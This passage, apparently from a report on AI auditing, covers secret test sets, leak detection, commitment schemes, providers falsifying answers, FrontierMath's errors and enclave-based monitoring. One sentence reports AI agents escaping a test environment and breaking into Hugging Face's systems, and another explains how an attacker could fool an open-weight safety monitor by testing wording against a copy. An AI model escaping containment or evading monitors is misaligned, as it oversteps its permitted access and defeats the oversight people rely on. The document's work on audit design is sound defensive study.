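ARC Prize groups its tasks by how widely it exposes them. Anyone can download the public tasks and practise on them. It sends the semi-private tasks to commercial models under zero-retention agreements, and acknowledges that some may leak over time. Only a few trusted parties have access to the private tasks. Its second test, ARC-AGI-2, has 120 semi-private and 120 private tasks, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

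The tiers also limit what can be learned from scores. In its 2025 contest, ARC Prize planned to show running scores on the semi-private tasks and to report results on the private tasks only once, after entries had closed. It also tells providers not to expect repeated testing and feedback, and it tests fewer models than it could, partly to limit exposure.

Auditors can't use their most closely guarded questions on the models people most want to test. ARC Prize, for example, runs contest entries in an environment it controls, but it can test a closed commercial model only by sending questions to the company. An enclave can ease this restriction, and an auditor could use one to test Gemini on AILuminate's reserve prompts.

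If an auditor uses 400 new questions in each audit, a reserve of 4,000 will last ten audits. An authority that audits five providers a year would exhaust it in two years. It could make the reserve last ten years by giving all five providers the same 400 questions each year, but then each set would have five chances to leak, and a provider audited late in the year might benefit from a leak at another company.

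As a compromise, the auditor can repeat half the questions. After a first audit with 400, each later audit uses 200 old questions and 200 new ones, so the reserve lasts 19 audits. The repeated questions make results easier to compare across years, and the new ones show whether the old ones have leaked.

Writing fresh questions for every round avoids reuse, but it takes more work, and one round's questions may be easier than the next's. New questions also introduce new errors, which fewer people can catch when the questions are secret.

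An auditor might save effort by generating variants of existing queries, such as keeping a loan application's structure but changing the income, or rewording a request for dangerous advice. The experiments with MATH suggest that this defeats simple memorisation. It is less effective if the provider recognises the template and trains on its own variants. Translation may not help much either because, as Rajore and colleagues explain, a model that has seen the English original can sometimes carry the answer over to another language.

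Every query set eventually needs replacing. ARC Prize releases a new version of its test roughly once a year so that its main results come from less exposed questions. An auditor can run both the old and new sets for one round to connect the two series of results, then publish the retired questions so that outsiders can judge them. Fixing the retirement date in advance is best, because an auditor who waits for proof of a leak may publish several inflated results first.

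### Signs that a set has leaked

The most direct check for a leak is to give the same model used and unused questions of equal difficulty. If it does clearly better on the used ones, something about them has probably reached the developer. The hard part is making the difficulty equal. An auditor can write all the questions at once and choose at random which to use first, so that the two sets differ only by chance.

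Chance alone can produce a large gap between scores on old and new questions. If a model answers 70% correctly, the difference between its scores on 200 old and 200 new questions has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, so the auditor can't be confident that a gap smaller than about 9 points is real. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap, the auditor would need about 1,300 questions of each kind.

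If the new questions were written later than the old ones, the auditor needs a comparison model that cannot have seen either set, such as an open-weight model that finished training before the first audit. Suppose the audited model scores 82% on the old questions and 70% on the new ones, while the comparison model scores 76% and 72%. The old questions are apparently about 4 points easier, so the other 8 points of the audited model's 12-point gap may come from a leak.

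A gap means the old questions no longer represent what users experience, but it doesn't show whether the provider trained on its logs or only repaired the failures the auditor reported.

ARC Prize watches the gap between its public and semi-private scores. Developers can practise on the public tasks, so if semi-private scores approach the public ones, the semi-private tasks may have leaked too. But the gap also narrows when a model can solve nearly all the tasks, so a narrower gap isn't proof of a leak. On ARC-AGI-3, the public tasks are harder and ARC Prize expects higher scores on the semi-private ones, so a leak would widen the gap instead.

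For open-source entries, ARC Prize accepts a new score only if the two results are within 10 percentage points of each other on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3. Chance alone can produce a gap of more than 3 points on ARC-AGI-2, because if a model solves half of the 120 semi-private tasks, that score alone has a standard error of about 4.6 points.

Schaeffer and colleagues' results suggest checks for contamination that need no new questions. An auditor can reword some old questions and see whether the score drops. It can also raise the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose its words more randomly. Going from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40. This is because a single unlikely word can stop a model from reproducing a memorised solution. Unusually high token probabilities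 on the reference answers may be the earliest warning, but the auditor can see them only if the provider discloses them.

All these checks can miss a leak. A few copies of the questions in the training data may not change the score, and if the reserve has leaked too, the old questions and the unused ones will look equally easy. Comparing questions in the same style also can't detect a developer that has trained for the style itself, as in the Arena experiment. To detect that, the auditor would need to test the same ability with a different kind of question.

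## Checking a result that rests on secret queries

Keeping the questions secret protects an audit from the provider but makes the result harder to check. The auditor has to work out whether the answers came from the system that users get. Everyone else has to decide whether to believe the auditor, usually without seeing the questions.

### Linking the audited model to the deployed one

The provider can't switch models during the audit if it commits to its weights beforehand and a proof or an enclave's report ties each audit answer to those weights. Customers may still get a different model if their answers come without such evidence. The commitment also doesn't cover filters, standing instructions or settings unless the provider includes them.

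The provider could extend the commitment to customers by signing a receipt for every answer, stating which committed model produced it. An auditor could later collect receipts from volunteers, pick 300 at random and demand a proof for each. If 1% of the answers had come from another model, the auditor would have a 95% chance of picking at least one that the provider couldn't prove. At zkLLM's rate of about 15 minutes per proof, 300 proofs would take about 75 hours. Godinot and colleagues note that cryptographic checks typically need the provider's active cooperation, so a regulator would probably have to require them.

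Attesting the production service would be faster than comparing answers statistically, because it takes a single connection instead of hundreds of queries. If customers' conversations also run in enclaves, a customer's software can read the signed measurement and compare it with the one the auditor saw. However, the measurement covers only one machine and doesn't rule out the provider having others. A provider that controls the customer's app could also skip the check and send the conversation to an unprotected machine, so some customers would need software from someone else. Attacks that steal attestation keys would also still work.

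An auditor can compare the audit's answers with answers gathered as an ordinary user without the provider's cooperation, but this catches only fairly large differences and doesn't explain them. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a test of several hundred very hard mathematics problems, nearly all unpublished. In April 2025, Epoch AI, the research institute that runs the test, found a score of about 10%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*. With so many problems, a gap that large can't be due to chance. But OpenAI had tested a pre-release version, and the set of problems had also changed, so the comparison alone can't show which of these differences mattered.

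A similar question arose over the smaller o3-mini. In a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a member of Epoch's team wrote that Epoch's own test gave 11%, while OpenAI had announced both a low score and one of at least 25%. The higher score might have come from extra computing power, tools or a majority vote over many attempts. Epoch was fairly sure that the public couldn't get that performance from the model. The higher score may therefore have been genuine but achieved with a setup that customers couldn't use.

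### A different model after the audit

A provider can also pass honestly and change its model afterwards. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much room this leaves. In their setting, a company's new model must give the same decisions as the old one on the audit set but may differ everywhere else. Even if the auditor chooses its queries as well as possible, the company can widen the gap between two groups by at least

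(N − B) / s

Here B is the number of audit queries and s is the size of the larger group. N is the number of people whose decisions the company could reverse to widen the gap, namely those it refused in the favoured group and those it approved in the other.

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants in each group and approves half of each, so the gap is zero. N is then 500 + 500 = 1,000. After an audit of 400 queries, the lender could deploy a model with a gap of (1,000 − 400) / 1,000, or 0.6.

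That figure assumes the auditor uses every query on a decision the lender might want to reverse. Such a sample would badly misstate the current gap because it would contain only refusals from one group and approvals from the other. Verma and colleagues therefore also consider an auditor whose sample has equal numbers from each group and must estimate the true gap to within a tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.05, at most 210 of the 400 queries can fall on decisions the lender might want to reverse, and the possible gap rises to 0.79. The auditor has to choose between a sample that measures the gap well and one that best restricts later changes.

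These numbers describe how much unfairness the certificate does not rule out, since no lender sets out to be as unfair as possible. They also assume a model flexible enough to fit any pattern of decisions. When Verma and colleagues used ordinary statistical models and neural networks instead, the later gaps were smaller than the theory allows. Larger audits reduced these gaps but did not eliminate them.

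Flexible models seem to lose little accuracy, though. In *Thinking Out of the (Black)-Box*, Godinot compared the most accurate version of several common kinds of model with the version that left the most room for changes after an audit. In most cases, choosing the second reduced accuracy by less than 1%.

Secrecy helps here because a company can preserve its answers on the audit set only if it knows what is in the set. Suppose the new model reverses 1% of all decisions, and the auditor sends the same 400 queries again through ordinary accounts. If the company never learned the queries, the auditor has a 98% chance of seeing at least one changed answer. With the retrieval protocol, the company knows the whole candidate set and could keep all its answers to that set the same, so the auditor would need new queries. Honest updates change answers too, so a changed answer doesn't prove bad faith,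 but it is a good reason to repeat the audit.

### What the auditor already knows

An auditor who knows the correct answers to its queries can look for signs of falsification, even without canaries from the deployed system. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) study an auditor with its own labelled examples, such as past loans with a record of who repaid. The auditor checks whether the answers are fair. It also checks whether they are about as accurate as a competent model's would be, because a provider that falsifies answers to look fair will usually make some of them wrong.

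For example, suppose the lender's model approves 60% of 200 men and 40% of 200 women, and is wrong about 60 of the 400 people. The auditor expects no more than 80 errors from a competent model. To hide the whole gap, the lender must change 40 answers. Suppose one in eight of the answers it could change to narrow the gap was already wrong. If the lender chooses among them without knowing which are wrong, it corrects 5 errors and creates 35, which brings the total to 90, and the auditor notices. It can safely change only about 26 answers, which hides 0.13 of the 0.20 gap.

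If the lender knows the auditor's labels, it can reverse its wrong decisions first. Suppose 30 of its 60 errors are approved men who didn't repay or refused women who would have. Reversing those 30 and then 10 correct decisions removes the gap and leaves 40 errors, so the falsified answers are more accurate than the honest ones.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a provider that knows which sets of answers the auditor would find believable can always choose one that is also fair. Such a set must exist, because otherwise the auditor could have concluded that the provider was unfair without sending any queries. A public dataset is therefore a poor source of labels, because the provider can look them up. The provider can be allowed to see the queries, as long as it can't find out which answers the auditor expects.

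Private labels give only partial protection. In tests with census data and celebrity photographs, a provider could typically hide a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points before its accuracy looked suspicious. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues then varied the number of labelled examples from 100 to 5,000. In one of the four cases shown, recognising whether a person was smiling, the gap that the provider could hide shrank to zero. In the other three, the provider could still hide some gap even with the largest sets. Competent models agree closely about smiles, so the auditor can set a strict limit on errors. On harder tasks, the auditor has to tolerate more errors, which gives the provider room to hide a gap.

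The method also depends on the labels. If the recorded outcomes already favour neither group, then in Garcia Bourrée and colleagues' mathematical model, making the answers fairer never moves them further from the labels, so the auditor detects nothing. But an honest lender whose weak model was wrong about 90 of the 400 applicants would look just like the one that falsified 40 answers.

### Judging single answers

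Without labels or canaries, an auditor can learn very little from yes-or-no answers. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,500 small classifiers and simulated a dishonest developer. To falsify an answer, the developer returned the model's response to a similar input that flipped the decision but kept the model's confidence about the same. The team then trained detectors to distinguish honest answers from falsified ones.

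When the detectors saw only the query and the decision, they did no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.50. More queries and larger detectors made no difference. This makes sense, because a refusal is a plausible reply to almost any application unless one knows something about the applicant or the model. Giving the detectors the model's raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average. Adding the internal layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06, and adding the layer nearest the input raised it by a further 0.05.

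Even with every layer, the average was only about 0.7. The classifiers were tiny, with five input values each, and the detectors learned from about a thousand other models whose falsified answers the researchers had labelled, a collection a real auditor wouldn't have. A provider might also falsify the internal values, although Goyal and colleagues think faking many layers consistently would be harder than flipping an answer. For an auditor limited to queries, the practical lesson is to collect private labels or answers from real customers before the audit starts.

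### The errors in FrontierMath

Even if the answers are genuine, the questions or the scoring can be wrong. Anyone can find and report a mistake in a public test, but when the test is secret, outsiders depend on the organisation that runs it. Mistakes can then last a long time, as they did in FrontierMath.

Epoch AI launched the FrontierMath test in November 2024 after working with more than 60 mathematicians. *FrontierMath*, by Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024), reported that experts reviewed every problem and that a second review of a random subsample found errors in about 1 in 20. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The following month, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). Together, these were 42% of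 the 350 problems.

An unlucky subsample can't explain the difference. If 42% of the problems had errors that the second reviewers could recognise, the chance of finding at most one in even a subsample of 20 would be about 1 in 3,000. The second reviewers probably missed most of the errors, though the test also grew after 2024, and the later review may have counted more kinds of fault.

Outsiders had little chance of discovering the errors, because only 12 of the problems are currently public. After the correction, scores rose but the ranking of models stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which summarises Epoch's posts. Errors that affect every model alike can leave a ranking unchanged, but in an audit that compares one system with a legal limit, they may decide whether the system passes.

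Epoch also could not simply have handed the test to a second organisation. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems, and Epoch may not share them without OpenAI's written permission, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI, whose own models were tested, has the problems and solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch withheld so that it could test models independently. OpenAI's promise not to train on the material was verbal, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

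### Committing to the questions in advance

An auditor can make a secret test easier to trust by committing to its choices before the audit and revealing some of them afterwards. For example, the auditor might use 400 questions from a reserve of 4,000.

| Step | Dispute it settles | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a salted hash of each question and of the scoring rule | Did the auditor change either after seeing the answers? | The size of the reserve |
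| Draw the 400 using a secret number and a public one | Did the auditor pick questions to get the result it wanted? | Nothing, until the auditor discloses its number |
| Have the provider or the enclave sign every answer | Did the system really give these answers? | Nothing new |
| Publish 40 of the 400 at random, with answers and scores | Are the questions and the scoring any good? | Those 40 questions and their general style |
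| Show the other 360 to a second auditor | Did the first auditor score and count correctly? | Everything the audit used, to one more organisation |

The salt is a long random number that the auditor adds to each question before hashing it. Without the salt, a provider could guess questions and check whether their hashes match the auditor's. A loan application with four fields and 30 possible values in each has only 810,000 versions, which an ordinary computer could try in seconds. Each question needs its own salt and hash so that the auditor can disclose one question without exposing the rest.

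To draw one question from a numbered list of 100, the auditor picks a secret number on Monday, say 73, and publishes a salted hash of it. On Tuesday a national lottery draws 58. The auditor adds the two numbers to get 131 and keeps the last two digits, which selects question 31. The auditor couldn't steer this choice, because it had committed to 73 before it knew the lottery result. The provider can't work out which question was selected, because it knows only the 58. In practice, the auditor would feed both numbers into a program that picks all 400 questions.

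This matters because an auditor that can choose its sample freely can change the result a lot. Suppose a chatbot breaks the rules on 5% of the reserve, and the auditor knows from earlier tests which questions cause violations. By trying 1,000 random samples and keeping the one with the most violations, the auditor could typically report a rate above 8%. An auditor that wanted to please the provider could keep the one with the fewest. The draw doesn't prevent an auditor from running several audits and publishing only one, so it should have to announce each audit in advance and report every result.

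A second public draw should decide which 40 questions are published, because an auditor free to choose could show only its best work. If a tenth of the 400 questions were faulty, the chance of drawing no faulty ones would be about 1%. If only 2% were faulty, the chance would be 43%, so this step catches widespread errors far better than rare ones. It also works only if readers can recognise a bad question, which the second reviewers of FrontierMath evidently couldn't always do, although publication brings in many more readers. Prompts about weapons may be too dangerous to publish, in which case only vetted reviewers could see them.

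The auditor then has to retire the 40 published questions. At that rate, disclosure uses up a tenth of the reserve over ten audits. Bringing in a second auditor doesn't directly use up any questions, but it adds another organisation that could leak them. The first auditor shouldn't choose the second, and the contracts with the question writers have to permit the sharing from the start.

Some tests avoid the problem because they have no secret answers. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a set of 68 unsolved mathematical problems written in Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs. Nobody can leak a solution before it has been found, and anyone can then verify it by computer. By late October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the problems, and Epoch AI (2026) lists each solution, with links to the proofs and the models' full working from its own attempts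 where these are public. Someone still has to translate each problem correctly into Lean, and Epoch warns that its translations may contain errors. This approach suits mathematics and some programming tasks, but no program can settle whether a chatbot's advice to a distressed teenager was acceptable.

### Dangerous prompts that the provider cannot read

Providers have good reasons to object to some forms of secrecy. They monitor conversations to find people who seek help with weapons, fraud or cyberattacks, and the queries in a safety audit look much like theirs. If everyone can send unreadable prompts so that auditors blend in, the provider can't find the people it is trying to stop by reading their prompts.

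The provider can run its usual safety filter inside the enclave, where it blocks dangerous prompts without showing them to staff. This also makes the audit more realistic, since the filter is part of the system that customers use. But a filter that judges one message at a time can miss a plan spread over many harmless-looking requests.

One proposal would let the provider search a longer record without reading it. The service stores conversations in encrypted form, and only an enclave holds the key. Beforehand, the provider and the customer sign a plan that lists what the provider may look for, such as attempts to make a biological weapon. An open-weight language model inside the enclave reads the conversations and applies the plan. The enclave releases only the agreed output, which can be as little as a yes or a no, and rejects any request outside the plan. If the model flags something innocent,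 the customer can submit further evidence to the enclave.

The design exists as a public demonstration that isn't yet secure enough for real data, and it would need changes before an auditor could rely on it. In the original version, the provider encrypts conversations after answering them, so it could read them before encrypting them. The audited model would therefore have to run in an enclave too. The hardware attacks described earlier apply to both enclaves. The monitoring model can also make mistakes, and because its weights are public, an attacker can test wording on a copy until something deceives it. Choosing at random among several monitoring models would make this attack harder.

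The plan also creates a risk for audits, because a provider allowed to ask narrow questions could use them to search for the auditor's prompts. Twelve yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one item among 4,096, so the plan has to limit the total number of answers as well as the length of each. Broad categories are also a problem, because a safety audit will legitimately trigger an alarm about weapons. The auditor would then have to explain what it was doing to clear itself, which would end a covert audit. The independent body suggested earlier for registering auditors' accounts could vouch for the account inside the enclave without telling the provider whose it was.

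### Limits on copying the model

A provider that can't read queries also can't tell whether an auditor is using them to copy its model. Goyal and colleagues cite research showing that ordinary access is enough to imitate a model, extract some of its training data or infer details of its design.

A limit on query volume deals with much of this concern and doesn't require reading anything. A yearly limit of 5,000 queries would allow twelve audits of 400 queries each and stay far below the scale of the copying campaigns that Anthropic described. The limit should also cover answer length, because a few long answers can help someone copy the model more than many short ones.

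Access to internal layers is harder to limit, because the values that help expose falsified answers also reveal a great deal about how the model works. An enclave could run the auditor's detector next to the model and release only its result, so the internal values never leave the machine.

### The provider's right to answer

A provider that fails an audit needs a fair chance to show that the auditor made a mistake, and the errors in FrontierMath suggest that such mistakes are a real possibility. But the provider's right to respond shouldn't give it control over the investigation. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. They could address only seven questions agreed beforehand and could not query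 the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Protecting trade secrets may justify some deletions, but a neutral person should decide which ones, and the provider can respond to the findings in a published reply.

A provider can't easily respond to evidence it can't see. Suppose an auditor finds 24 violations in 400 answers, a rate of 6%, and the limit is 5%. The provider says some of the 24 answers were acceptable. If the auditor hands over all 24 cases, the provider can fix only those. The auditor could instead disclose 12 chosen at random and let a neutral reviewer rule on the provider's objections.

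If the reviewer decides that 3 of the 12 were acceptable, applying that proportion to all 24 would leave 18 violations, a rate of 4.5%, and the provider would pass. But 12 cases are too few to rely on. At the usual 95% confidence level, anywhere from 3 to 11 of the 24 could be acceptable, so the violation rate could be anywhere from 3.25% to 5.25%. The reviewer therefore has to read the other 12 as well, but doesn't need to show them to the provider.

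The reviewer should also check the 376 answers that passed, because a provider will contest only the mistakes that hurt it. If the auditor overlooked violations in just 2% of those answers, the count of violations rises from 18 to 25 or 26. The rate is then about 6.4%, and the provider fails after all.
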